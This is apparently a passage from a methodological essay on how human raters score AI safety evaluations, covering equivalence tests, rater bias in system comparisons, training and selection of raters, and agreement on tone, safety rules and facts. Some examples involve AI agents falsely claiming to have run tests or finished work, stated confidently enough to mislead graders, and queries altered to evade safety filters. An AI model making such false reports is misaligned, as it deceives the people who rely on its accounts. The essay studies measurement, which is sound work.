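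Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each category, alongside kappa. Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of items that both raters scored "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" scores they gave. The ophthalmologists reached 94% on "yes" but only 22% on "no", so they rarely agreed on a "no". When the comparison is with an expert benchmark, sensitivity and specificity are even more useful, because an evaluator can use them in the formula to calculate the error at any plausible true rate.

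### Testing whether a rater is within tolerance

If experts have scored every transcript, the evaluator can subtract one rate from the other. Usually the experts score only a sample, and the evaluator uses the difference in that sample to estimate how the non-expert would compare with them on the rest. This estimate has its own margin of error.

An equivalence test takes that margin into account. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator states the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then tests separately whether the true difference could exceed it in the positive direction and in the negative direction. If they can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they may conclude that the raters are equivalent for the purpose at hand. They can reach the same decision by checking whether the 90% confidence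 interval for the difference lies entirely inside the stated limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.

For a rate, the evaluator can calculate the interval from the mismatches. If the rater and the experts disagree on a share d of n transcripts and their measured rates differ by D, the standard error of the difference is approximately

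√((d − D²) / n).

In the worked example, the rater raised 40 false alarms and missed 20 false claims in 500 transcripts, so d is 0.12, D is 0.04 and the standard error is about 1.5 points. The next table uses the same error rates and varies only the number of transcripts that experts also score.

| Transcripts | False alarms | Misses | Difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within 5 points? |
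|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 2 | +4 | −4.0 to 12.0 | No | Not established |
| 500 | 40 | 20 | +4 | 1.5 to 6.5 | Yes | Not established |
| 5,000 | 400 | 200 | +4 | 3.2 to 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

With 50 transcripts, an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between the rater and the experts, but the data are compatible with an error of 12 points. With 5,000 transcripts, the difference is highly significant, but the evaluator can be confident that it is smaller than 5 points. An evaluator who took "no significant difference" as proof of accuracy would therefore accept the rater in the first case and reject the rater in the second, even though the second provides much stronger evidence that the error is small.

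Medical researchers have often mistaken a non-significant difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the claim rested on a non-significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set beforehand.

The test also needs more expert work when the rater is more biased. The rater in the table differs from the experts by 4 of the 5 permitted points, so the interval must be very narrow, which takes about 3,200 transcripts. If another rater disagreed with the experts just as often, but misses and false alarms balanced so that the observed difference was zero, about 130 transcripts would be enough. These figures assume that the transcripts are independent, so an evaluator whose transcripts come from a handful of tasks will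 need more.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies the test to numerical ratings. Annotators compared pairs of texts on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. All eight averages fell within 0.06 of 3, and none differed significantly from it. Because a failure to find a difference isn't evidence of equality, the researchers also ran the equivalence test, using a margin of 0.30 points that they had set in advance, and all eight averages passed.

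They justified the 0.30 margin as less than a tenth of the scale. That would not satisfy Tomek and colleagues, who think the margin should depend on the consequences of acting on the result. Other researchers derive the margin from human disagreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator, sets it as a fraction of the natural variation between annotators. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace one human score per item with a model's score and allow disagreement on the panel to grow by at most 10%. At the test's standard panel size, agreement may fall by up to 0.02 if the humans' alpha is 0.8, and by up to 0.07 if it is 0.3.

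A margin of this kind makes sense for deciding whether a new rater is as good as the existing ones, since no rater should have to agree with people who disagree with each other. It is a poor way to set the tolerance for a measured rate, because the test gets easier as the experts disagree more, while a decision based on the rate may need just as much precision. Omar and colleagues limit the problem by advising against the test when human agreement is below 0.2, which would exclude the pooled scores of the three psychiatrists. Their test also measures agreement rather than rates, so a rater could pass it and still put the rate outside the tolerance.

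AltRA-Test is also one-sided. It is a non-inferiority test, used to check only whether the new rater is worse than the old ones by more than the margin, because higher agreement is not a problem. A measured rate usually needs limits on error in both directions, since it can mislead by being too high or too low. One limit may be enough if only one direction is dangerous, for example if the main concern is that raters might understate how often a chatbot encourages self-harm.

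### Correlation and limits of agreement

Correlation can't replace this test, because a constant gap between two raters leaves the correlation unchanged, as it does the consistency version of the intraclass correlation. Rates have the same problem. For the rater with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the formula reduces to p = 0.1 + 0.7t, a straight line. If this rater scored twenty AI systems, the measured rates would correlate perfectly with the true ones, apart from sampling error, but individual rates could still be up to 10 points too high or 20 points too low.

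Correlation can also miss a bias that varies along the scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* compares two sets of paired scores. In the original set, the two raters differed mostly at random, and the correlation was 0.93. The researchers then modified the data so that one rater scored too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top, and the correlation was 0.94.

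Limits of agreement, which Bland and Altman introduced in 1983, describe the differences themselves. The evaluator subtracts the expert's score from the non-expert's for each item, and then calculates

mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences.

About 95% of the differences between a non-expert's scores and an expert's should fall within two standard deviations of the mean difference. Suppose a non-expert scores 100 reports from 1 to 10 and gives them 0.5 points more than the expert on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. Most differences should then fall between about −1.9 and +2.9, so the non-expert could score a new report nearly three points too high.

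The average score is much more reliable. The standard error of the mean difference is 1.2 / √100, or 0.12, so the 90% interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 0.7. With a tolerance of one point, this non-expert's average scores are accurate enough to use, but their scores for single reports are not. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the tolerance applies to average scores or to single reports.

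The calculation assumes that the differences have the same mean and spread along the whole scale and roughly follow a normal distribution, as *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* explains. Bland and Altman proposed checking this by plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on medical AI models, includes an example in which one method gave readings 27 units lower than another on average, with limits of about −95 and +41. The plot showed that the differences scattered around zero at low values and the methods disagreed consistently only above 400, so the average of −27 described neither end of the range well. On a five-point rubric the assumptions can only hold roughly, because the differences are whole numbers and a rater can't score above an expert who has already given a 5.

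### Comparing two systems

Evaluators often care less about a single rate than about whether one system is safer than another, or whether an update has helped. It is tempting to think that the raters' errors then cancel, since the same people scored both systems. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

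When two systems are compared, the false alarms they have in common cancel, but the measured difference is smaller than the true one. For the rater with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, it is 70% of its true size. If an update halves an agent's rate of false claims from 10% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 17% to 13.5%, a drop of only about a fifth. The systems are still ranked in the right order, provided that the rater does better than guessing.

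Scoring errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between agents. Advani found that confident closing messages misled model graders, and they may mislead people too. Suppose agent A makes false claims in 30% of its transcripts, but states them so confidently that raters catch only half. Agent B makes false claims in 20%, but writes more tentatively, and raters catch 90%. Specificity is 0.95 for both. The measured rates are 18.5% for A and 22% for B, so A appears safer even though it makes false claims more often. With 1,000 transcripts from each agent, raters would still score 88% correctly overall, and that figure would not reveal that the ranking was reversed.

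*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an exact formula for the error in a comparison. Each system's bias is its false alarms minus its misses, both as a share of all its transcripts, and the error in the measured difference is one system's bias minus the other's. Agent A's bias is 3.5 − 15, or −11.5 points, and agent B's is 4 − 2, or +2 points. The error is therefore −13.5 points, which turns a true difference of +10 into a measured −3.5.

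Crayton tested this on comparisons between prompts, where the same algebra applies. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and follow-up prompts put different kinds of pressure on them. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with a language model, labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. Another language model relabelled some of the responses using a written rubric, and its labels served as the reference.

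In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.916. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged responses that are real cases, and a perfect score is 1. Yet the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 error in 38 responses) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 in 21) under another, though a statistical test couldn't rule out that the rates were equal. The better evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model was given the same question under each prompt.

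| Comparison | Scorer, points | Reference, points | Scorer's error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing certainty that the model knows the answer, against a neutral prompt | +9.3 | +2.3 | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) |
| Also insisting that the subject exists, against a neutral prompt | +11.3 | +7.0 | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) |
| Insisting that the subject exists, against telling the model to assume so | −16.3 | −16.7 | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) |

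According to the scorer, expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. The reference labels put the increase at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, so most of the apparent effect came from scoring errors. A second reference model also gave 2.3 points. On the middle comparison, however, it gave 10.7, close to the scorer's figure, so whether the scorer exaggerated that effect depends on which reference model one trusts. No comparison changed direction. The study is good evidence that a high overall score can hide a distorted comparison, but because no human labelled any of the responses, it doesn't show how often human raters produce one.

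The measured accuracy also depends on which responses are checked. When Crayton used a sample of 550 responses with many difficult cases, the scorer's F1 was 0.669 instead of 0.916. A sample of hard cases helps show what goes wrong, but it doesn't give the error rates for ordinary ones. An evaluator who checked raters on hard transcripts from one system and typical transcripts from the other could find a difference in accuracy that came only from the sampling.

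A tolerance set for single rates is too loose for comparing two rates, because if each may be wrong by 5 points, the difference between them may be wrong by 10. Crayton calculated how errors of this size in the reference labels would affect the three comparisons, and only the largest difference was sure to keep its direction. An evaluator who wants to compare two systems should therefore set the tolerance on the difference itself. Experts and non-experts then score both systems on the same tasks, and the evaluator tests whether the two groups find equivalent differences between the systems. Checking separately that the raters' error rates are equal requires many responses. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point gap between two false-positive rates of around 20% to 30% takes about 292 clean responses per condition.

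## What short training changes

An evaluator can try to prevent scoring mistakes by training the raters first. Short training usually has several parts that target different kinds of mistake.

### What each part is meant to correct

Written instructions supply the rules and background that a rater lacks. For the agent that claims to have finished its work, they might include the rule that "all tests pass" is a false claim if the agent never ran the tests. Instructions are easy to provide, but raters can skim them without anyone noticing.

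Scored examples show raters what experts count as breaking a rule. A rater may understand the rule about false claims and still not know whether "I've gone through the files" breaks it. Contrasting pairs are two similar transcripts, one with the behaviour and one without. Comparing them should help raters notice the feature that differs and ignore shared features, such as a confident tone.

Practice with feedback corrects mistakes that raters don't know they are making. The rater scores a transcript and then sees the expert score and the reason for it. A norming session does much the same in a group, mainly to reduce differences between raters, such as one being stricter than the others. Personnel psychologists, who study how managers rate employees, call a combination of these methods frame-of-reference training. The trainer explains what each score means, the raters practise on examples,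 and feedback brings their standard closer to the trainer's.

An entry test keeps out people who score badly, but it teaches nothing unless the evaluator gives feedback on it.

### Three quick methods with GPT-3 text

In 2021, Clark, August and colleagues tested instructions, examples and contrasting pairs as separate training methods in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. Each crowdworker read five short passages of one type (stories, local news articles or recipes) and judged whether a person or GPT-3, an early large language model, had written each one. GPT-3 had written half of the passages overall. Each method had 130 workers for each type of passage.

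Without training, workers were right 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, no better than chance. Other untrained workers had reached 57.9% with GPT-2, its weaker predecessor.

The instructions told workers to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. In the examples training, workers judged three practice passages and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each. The contrasting pairs training matched each of these passages with one from the opposite source that had the same opening prompt, and workers guessed which one the machine had written. The table averages the results over the three domains. The share of human texts recognised follows from the other figures, because half of the passages were human.

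| Training | Correct | GPT-3 texts recognised | Human texts recognised | Passages called machine-written | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 64% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 65% | 37% | 49% |
| Examples with feedback | 55% | 50% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Contrasting pairs | 53% | 50% | 56% | 48% | 53% |

Only the examples produced a significant improvement overall. Their gains in individual domains were not significant, at 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news.

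The training methods changed how often workers said "machine" more than how well they told the texts apart. Untrained workers called only 35% of the passages machine-written, and their comments suggest this was because many underestimated how well a machine could write. After training with pairs, workers recognised more of the GPT-3 texts but also mistook more human texts for machine-written ones. The share they called machine-written, 48%, was close to the true share of 50% only because their misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

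Examples also changed what workers paid attention to. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 comments each from untrained workers and workers trained with examples. Reasons about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33% of the total, while reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%. The shift made sense because GPT-3 already wrote fluently, but accuracy rose by only five points. Confidence rose more, with "definitely" answers up from 50% to 65%. Agreement between workers stayed close to chance, with Krippendorff's alpha no higher than 0.11 in any condition. A trained rater's confidence or better-sounding explanation is weak evidence that the training worked.

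These results provide little evidence about current AI text, and they are also an imperfect guide to scoring with a rubric. Raters can't be taught to tell who wrote a recipe, because the answer isn't in the text. An agent's record, by contrast, can show that it never ran the tests, so a rater who learns the rule and reads carefully can score it correctly. The training was also extremely short. Three examples may correct a belief that machines write badly, but they can't cover the ways a behaviour may appear in real transcripts.

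Long experience with chatbots may help raters more than short training does. Someone who uses chatbots every day has seen far more than three examples of their writing, and is unlikely to treat poor grammar as a sign of machine-written text. Clark and colleagues suggest training qualified raters over a longer period. They also cite a 2020 study by Ippolito and colleagues in which trained raters detected GPT-2 text 71.4% of the time, though its set-up was too different for a direct comparison. Experience with chatbots could help raters on safety tasks by making them less impressed by typical AI phrasing, but they would still need to learn what a particular rubric counts as harmful. Evaluators should at least ask raters how much they use chatbots, because this could explain why two groups with the same training differ in accuracy.

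### Seven clinical trainees and a workshop

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, measured raters' agreement with experts before and after a norming session, on a task much closer to safety measurement. Their benchmark, Cognitive Atrophy Bench, tests how language models respond to people who describe mental-health problems. It is meant to detect responses that take over a user's thinking, for example by making a decision for them instead of helping them reflect.

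Three clinical experts wrote a rubric with 20 attributes. Five describe the user's message, including how emotional it is and whether it asks for a solution. Ten describe the response, including how directive it is and whether its empathy fits what the user said. The last five are yes/no flags, such as one for validation that might reinforce harmful thoughts.

The seven raters were students in clinical programmes, from master's to doctoral level. One had experience of suicide-risk assessment, and others had worked in psychotherapy, forensic mental health or crisis support. Badawi and colleagues deliberately chose people with clinical training, so laypeople with the same preparation would probably do worse.

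The raters studied a detailed manual and practised. In the first test round, each independently scored responses from five models. The raters then worked through their disagreements in a workshop, and each scored a second set of responses. According to the paper's appendix, the second set differed from the first, so raters couldn't improve just by remembering the cases they had discussed. In each round, Badawi and colleagues compared up to 400 scores per rater with scores that the three experts had agreed on.

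| Rater | Agreement with experts, first round | Second round | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 (excluded) | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |
| Average of the six retained | 74.2% | 78.8% | +4.6 |
| Average of all seven | 73.6% | 77.4% | +3.8 |

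The researchers kept the six raters who improved and excluded the seventh. These six agreed with the experts on 76.1% to 82.8% of the second-round scores, after gains of 0.8 to 7.8 points. Their Cohen's kappa with the experts, weighted to give partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.65 for the user's message and 0.67 for the response.

The results are compatible with Badawi and colleagues' conclusion that the workshop was effective, but the study had no group that scored both sets without attending a workshop. The raters might have improved through practice alone, or the second set might have been easier. A round of 400 scores covers only five user messages, because each message produced 80 scores, five for the message and 15 for each of its five responses. If agreement on one message was 20 points higher than on the message it replaced, that alone would raise a rater's average by 4 points,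 nearly the whole gain.

The individual gains don't show whether the workshop improved scoring either. Raters 5 and 6 began low and gained the most, which would happen if the workshop corrected their misunderstandings, but people who do unusually badly in one round also tend to do better in the next by chance. Even if all 400 scores in a round were independent, chance could move one rater's result by about 6 points in either direction between rounds. Scores for the same response are related, so the real margin is wider. Changes as small as rater 4's gain of 0.8 points and rater 7's loss of 0.9 therefore can't be distinguished from no change.

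The study can't show the total effect of the training. The raters had to know the rubric before scoring the first set, and they also had years of prior study. Their first-round agreement of about 74% therefore reflects both the manual and what they already knew. To measure the manual's effect, the researchers would have needed raters who scored the same responses without it.

The agreement figures also depend on lenient matching for six attributes. On empathy and two measures of the user's emotion, a rater who gave a 1 counted as matching an expert who gave a 2. On topic shift, language matching and whether the model accepted the user's account, 0 and 1 counted as the same score. The other 14 attributes required an exact match. When Badawi and colleagues compared the retained raters with each other, lenient matching raised average agreement from 69.3% to 75.6%. The matching rule alone therefore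 added 6.3 points, more than the average gain between rounds.

### Selection without learning

Excluding a weak rater raises the average even if nobody has learned anything. Dropping rater 7 raises average agreement in the second round from 77.4% to 78.8%. An evaluator who compared all seven raters in the first round with the remaining six in the second would see a gain of 5.2 points, of which 3.8 come from the change between rounds and 1.4 from dropping rater 7.

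An entry test can have a much larger effect. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 50 are careful and score 90% of transcripts correctly, and 50 are careless and score 60% correctly, for an average accuracy of 75%. The evaluator gives each applicant ten transcripts and accepts those who get at least nine right. About 37 careful and two careless applicants will pass, and their average accuracy will be about 88%, although no applicant has become more accurate. If the test were a single transcript, 45 careful and 30 careless applicants would pass, and average accuracy would rise only to 78%.

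Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used a strict selection process of this kind. They needed crowdworkers to read paragraphs written by language models and judge whether the main answer to a quiz question was correct and how confidently the text expressed it. They first sent 117 workers one question with three model outputs, and 32 gave the expected judgements. The 32 then took a test of about an hour, and the researchers kept the best 15, about one in eight of the original group.

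The researchers chose clear cases for both tests, which made it fair to mark answers right or wrong. But the main task also included paragraphs with ambiguous expressions of confidence. A worker could pass the tests by reading carefully and following the instructions, without showing any skill on these harder cases. Passing also did not guarantee careful work later, as five of the 15 did much worse once the main task began.

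In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) selected raters by how closely they matched the researchers' own judgements. The raters scored how certain a phrase such as "I think it's" sounded, from 1 to 7. In each of five languages, 15 people rated 15 model outputs that the researchers had already coded. The six closest to the researchers' coding went on to rate the full set, and the researchers used three of them, chosen by how long they took.

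Even after this selection, Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters, was only between 0.26 and 0.45. Band and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed much more on whether an answer was correct, with kappa between 0.76 and 0.85. They could compare the text with a known answer, whereas how certain a phrase sounds depends partly on the reader. Selection can remove careless readers, but those who remain may still understand the same phrase differently.

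Selecting people who agree with the researchers also makes later agreement hard to interpret. If the researchers have an unusual view of what "most likely" means, applicants who share it will be more likely to pass the test.

Luck also inflates the entry-test scores of people who pass. Suppose 15 applicants who would each get 75% of items right in the long run take a 15-item test. The best six will average about 85% by chance, but about 75% on new items. An evaluator who reports the entry-test score as the raters' accuracy will therefore overstate it, especially if the test is short. To estimate the selected raters' error rates, the evaluator needs to have them score new transcripts that experts have also scored.

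Whether raters are accurate because of training or because of selection may not matter for a single measurement, but it matters when someone reuses the method. An evaluator who copies the training materials but skips the entry test may get much worse raters, and one who copies both may find fewer good applicants in the new pool. To measure the effect of training separately, the evaluator could randomly assign recruits to receive the training or not, then have everyone score the same new transcripts. The comparison should include those who would have failed the entry test, because comparing only those who passed would be misleading if training affects who passes.

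### Making the rubric easier to apply

An evaluator can also reduce the need for training by simplifying the rubric, because raters make fewer mistakes when they have fewer distinctions to draw. Some evidence comes from *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), which compared two ways of marking errors in translated texts. In the detailed scheme, annotators mark each faulty passage and choose the category and severity of the error, and a formula turns these choices into a score. In the simpler scheme, they choose only the severity and enter the overall score themselves.

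Almaghout and colleagues report that people agreed far less when annotation was more detailed. On texts from a 2023 translation evaluation, annotators' marks had an F1 of 0.51 when any overlap between marked passages counted as a match. When the category also had to match, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward wording and 0.18 for grammar. Annotators often marked the same passage but disagreed about what was wrong with it.

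This doesn't show how much a simpler scheme would help, because the researchers applied the two schemes to different texts. The category figures do suggest one possible simplification. If an evaluator only needs the share of translations with a serious error, annotators don't need to classify each error as grammar or wording. Asking them to do so adds work and disagreement without changing that share.

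Cognitive Atrophy Bench gives evidence that another common suggestion, replacing graded scales with yes/no questions, is not a general solution. In the second round, the six retained raters agreed with the experts on 73.3% of the yes/no flags, compared with 87.3% of the graded scores for the user's message and 77.9% of those for the response. Random guessing would match a yes/no answer half the time and a three-point score a third of the time, so the flags should have had an advantage. However, lenient matching raised agreement on some of the graded attributes, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two formats.

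Badawi and colleagues attribute the flags' low agreement to the rarity of positive cases, but positive cases don't seem to have been rare. In the main results, raters answered "yes" to between 53% and 66% of the flags on average, depending on the model and the type of conversation. Rarity can also explain only a low kappa, since it usually raises percentage agreement.

Agreement may depend more on how the questions are worded than on how many answers they allow. The group of five attributes of the user's message had the highest agreement, even though two of them also had only two options. One of them asks whether the user explicitly seeks a solution, which a rater can often answer by pointing to a sentence. "Is the response directive?" asks for an overall impression of a response that may suggest one thing firmly and another tentatively. To answer yes or no, raters must decide how much directive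 language is enough, and they can set different thresholds.

Merging points on a scale after scoring can also make agreement look better than it is. Two raters who choose at random among three scores will agree a third of the time. If the evaluator then treats the two lowest scores as the same, the raters will agree about 56% of the time, although they are still guessing. The merged scores may be adequate for the decision, but the evaluator needs to compare agreement on them with the new chance level.

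Merging scores into bands removes only the disagreements within a band. Rathi and colleagues merged their seven-point ratings into weak certainty (1–2), moderate certainty (3–5) and strong certainty (6–7). Two raters who gave 3 and 5 would then count as agreeing, but a 5 and a 6 would still count as a disagreement. They found that raters disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong, and the merged scale kept that boundary.

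Another approach is to make comparison part of the task, instead of only showing contrasting pairs during training. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who found that annotators agreed more when they marked two translations of the same text together than when they marked each separately. This could suit an evaluator who wants to know which of two chatbots gives safer answers. It is less suitable for estimating how often either gives a dangerous answer, because the better of two replies may still be dangerous.

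An evaluator can also split a broad question into narrower ones. If a program checks which files an agent opened, as in the study by Smyth and colleagues, the rater only needs to learn what counts as a claim to have read all the files. Splitting a question further can reduce accuracy, because mistakes accumulate. If a rater must answer three questions correctly to reach the right result, and has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, the result will be right about 86% of the time.

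## Which judgements briefly trained raters get right

How many mistakes raters still make after training depends heavily on what they have to judge. Anyone who reads a chatbot's reply can see whether it asks a question. Deciding whether the reply breaks a safety rule also takes interpretation, and checking its facts takes knowledge or research. To judge whether an AI system meant to deceive someone, a rater has to infer an intention that the transcript may not show.

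Researchers have tested non-expert raters on all of these judgements, but against different standards. Some compared raters with experts, and others with language models or with errors the researchers had planted, so 80% agreement in one study may not be comparable to 80% in another. Most of the raters also received only written instructions and perhaps a few examples, which is less training than an evaluator could give in an hour or two.

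### Visible conduct and tone

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* examines 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to support them. It compares three communication experts' median scores for the supporter's replies with scores from crowdworkers and from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model. All three experts co-wrote the paper. Two are senior professors, and the third trained with one of them.

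Across 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the model and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but the median of its per-question results is 0.33. The table shows ten of the questions.

| Question about the reply | Who scored it besides the experts | Two experts | Crowdworkers and experts | Model and experts |
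|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it express warmth or concern? | One freelancer, trained for up to an hour | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Does it explore the person's experiences? | Same | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Does it communicate understanding? | Same | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| How much practical advice does it give? | Two to four crowdworkers | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| How much emotional support does it give? | Same | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
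| Would it make the person feel understood? | Same | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Would it make the person feel cared for? | Same | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Does the supporter encourage the person to say more? | Two to eleven crowdworkers, shown examples | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Does the supporter turn to their own experiences? | Same | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Does the supporter dismiss the person's emotions? | Same | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

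Crowdworkers agreed more with the experts about what a reply did than about how it would make someone feel. On one set of replies, their kappa with the experts was 0.34 for whether the reply gave practical advice, but 0.14 to 0.20 for six questions about feelings, such as whether the person would feel understood, accepted or cared for. On another set, it was 0.43 for whether the reply encouraged the person to say more and 0.12 for whether it dismissed their emotions.

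Even on visible conduct, the crowdworkers' kappas were usually well below the experts'. On practical advice, two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.77, more than twice the crowdworkers' figure. Crowdworkers also didn't reliably do best on the questions where the experts agreed most. The correlation between the two sets of kappas was only 0.17, compared with 0.67 for the language model, so an evaluator can't assume that non-experts will score a question well because experts do.

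The trained freelancers did better than the other groups. They came from Upwork, an online marketplace, and received feedback on 100 practice annotations and occasional checks. On two of the three questions, a single trained freelancer agreed with the experts' median score more closely than two experts agreed with each other. The researchers' conclusion that training didn't close the gap with the experts holds only for the third question, about exploring experiences. Comparing the freelancers with a median slightly favours them, and they also rated short replies on a three-point scale, so training may not explain their whole advantage.

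Raters can agree well on single replies and still get the overall rate badly wrong. The freelancers judged that half of the replies they scored communicated a strong understanding of the person's experiences, while the experts put the figure at 20%. This 30-point difference is six times the tolerance in the example with 500 transcripts, even though the freelancers' kappa on this question was higher than the experts'. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, so their mistakes did not cancel out. An evaluator who relied on them would consider a chatbot more empathic than experts would.

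Whether the experts were right depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. In one set of conversations, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies. On six of nine questions, the crowdworkers agreed with them more closely than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). This could mean that crowdworkers are better at predicting how a reply feels to its recipient. But the empathy study notes that the crowdworkers and the recipients may both have been generous out of politeness, which would make their scores similar even if the crowdworkers were no more perceptive than the experts.

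### Applying a safety rule

To judge whether a text breaks a written rule, a rater must understand both the text and the limits of the rule. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BABELSAFE* with people recruited on Prolific, a platform for research participants. Their benchmark contains questions to AI systems and the systems' answers in 13 language settings. Each text is paired with a safety rule drawn from the relevant region's regulations or policy documents. Each rater saw a text, its rule and the category of risk, and decided whether the text broke the rule. The instructions included two worked examples and told raters that they needed no expertise.

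For each language setting, the researchers sampled 20 texts from each of four categories, and ten people judged each text. The table gives the share of individual judgements that matched the benchmark's labels.

| Kind of text | Average | Lowest language setting | Highest language setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple queries | 88.1% | 85.0% (Spanish) | 91.5% (Chinese) |
| Queries in a professional or bureaucratic style | 82.8% | 80.5% (Korean) | 85.5% (Chinese) |
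| Queries altered to get past safety filters | 82.8% | 80.5% (Spanish) | 85.5% (Dutch) |
| Responses | 72.6% | 69.5% (Italian) | 75.0% (Chinese) |

Agreement was lower for responses than for queries in every language setting. The purpose of a simple query is usually clear. The instructions, for example, contrast someone who asks how to break into a house with someone who asks about the legal consequences of doing so. The responses were much harder to sort because the researchers had designed them to lie close to the limits of the rules. The unsafe ones avoided openly malicious wording, and the safe ones seemed to cooperate before steering towards something harmless. The researchers also matched 1,000 extra safe responses in the full benchmark to unsafe ones in tone, length and level of detail, so that style would not reveal which were safe.

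An ordinary chatbot will produce many obviously safe responses, and raters would probably do better on those, so the drop from 88.1% to 72.6% doesn't show that responses are always harder to judge than queries. The 72.6% figure is a better guide to how raters handle borderline cases, which matter most when an evaluator compares systems that seldom break rules openly.

For a rare behaviour, even 88.1% accuracy would be too low because false alarms would inflate the reported rate. If 5% of a chatbot's responses were unsafe, raters who correctly judged 88.1% of both safe and unsafe responses would report a rate of about 16%. With 72.6% accuracy on both, they would report about 30%.

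These percentages measure agreement with language models, not with experts. Five models judged each text against its rule, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the texts that at least four models labelled the same way, as safe or unsafe. Removing the other texts probably made the human raters look more accurate, unless people and models find different texts difficult. The models may also have made the same mistake on some of the remaining texts. Legal professionals checked whether the rules matched the regulations, but the researchers don't report that they checked the labels on individual texts.

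The raters' votes suggest that some of the labels should be checked again. If each of the ten raters had an independent 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, most of them would match it on about 89% of responses. In fact, most matched it on 82.7%, and at least half disagreed with it on the other 45 of 260 responses. The disagreements were concentrated on certain responses, which suggests a shared interpretation more than scattered carelessness. An expert would have to read those 45 responses to determine whether the raters or the models had misunderstood the rule.

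Raters also disagree considerably when the rule is about how an AI assistant should treat its user. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 responses. The researchers gave them nearly the same material as the model grader, asked them to explain the problems they found, and included attention checks. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between the model grader and the workers' average.

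When the researchers examined disagreements between the workers and the model, they tended to agree with the model. They suspected that the workers lacked knowledge of the subject or had spent too little time on each response. The researchers had designed the test and inspected the disagreements informally, so their view is weaker evidence than a blind expert benchmark. But because the workers had to explain their judgements and pass attention checks, inattention is less likely to account for all of the disagreement.

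Agreement can also be low on tasks that don't involve safety rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowdworkers with three human coders on tasks from 14 research papers, using 20 texts from each. Agreement between crowdworkers and coders averaged an alpha of 0.199. Language models averaged 0.329 and agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did on 11 of the 14 papers. Neither figure is high, so some of these tasks may have been hard for anyone to score consistently.

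### Factual and technical correctness

Raters can often check a factual claim by looking it up, which they can't do for tone or borderline rule-breaking. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether raters notice factual errors planted in answers to 40 general questions. They had GPT-4 write the answers to a specified length, with specified numbers of factual and language errors, and edited those that did not follow the instructions. One answer with major errors, to a question about stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented practice that combined flute-playing with yoga.

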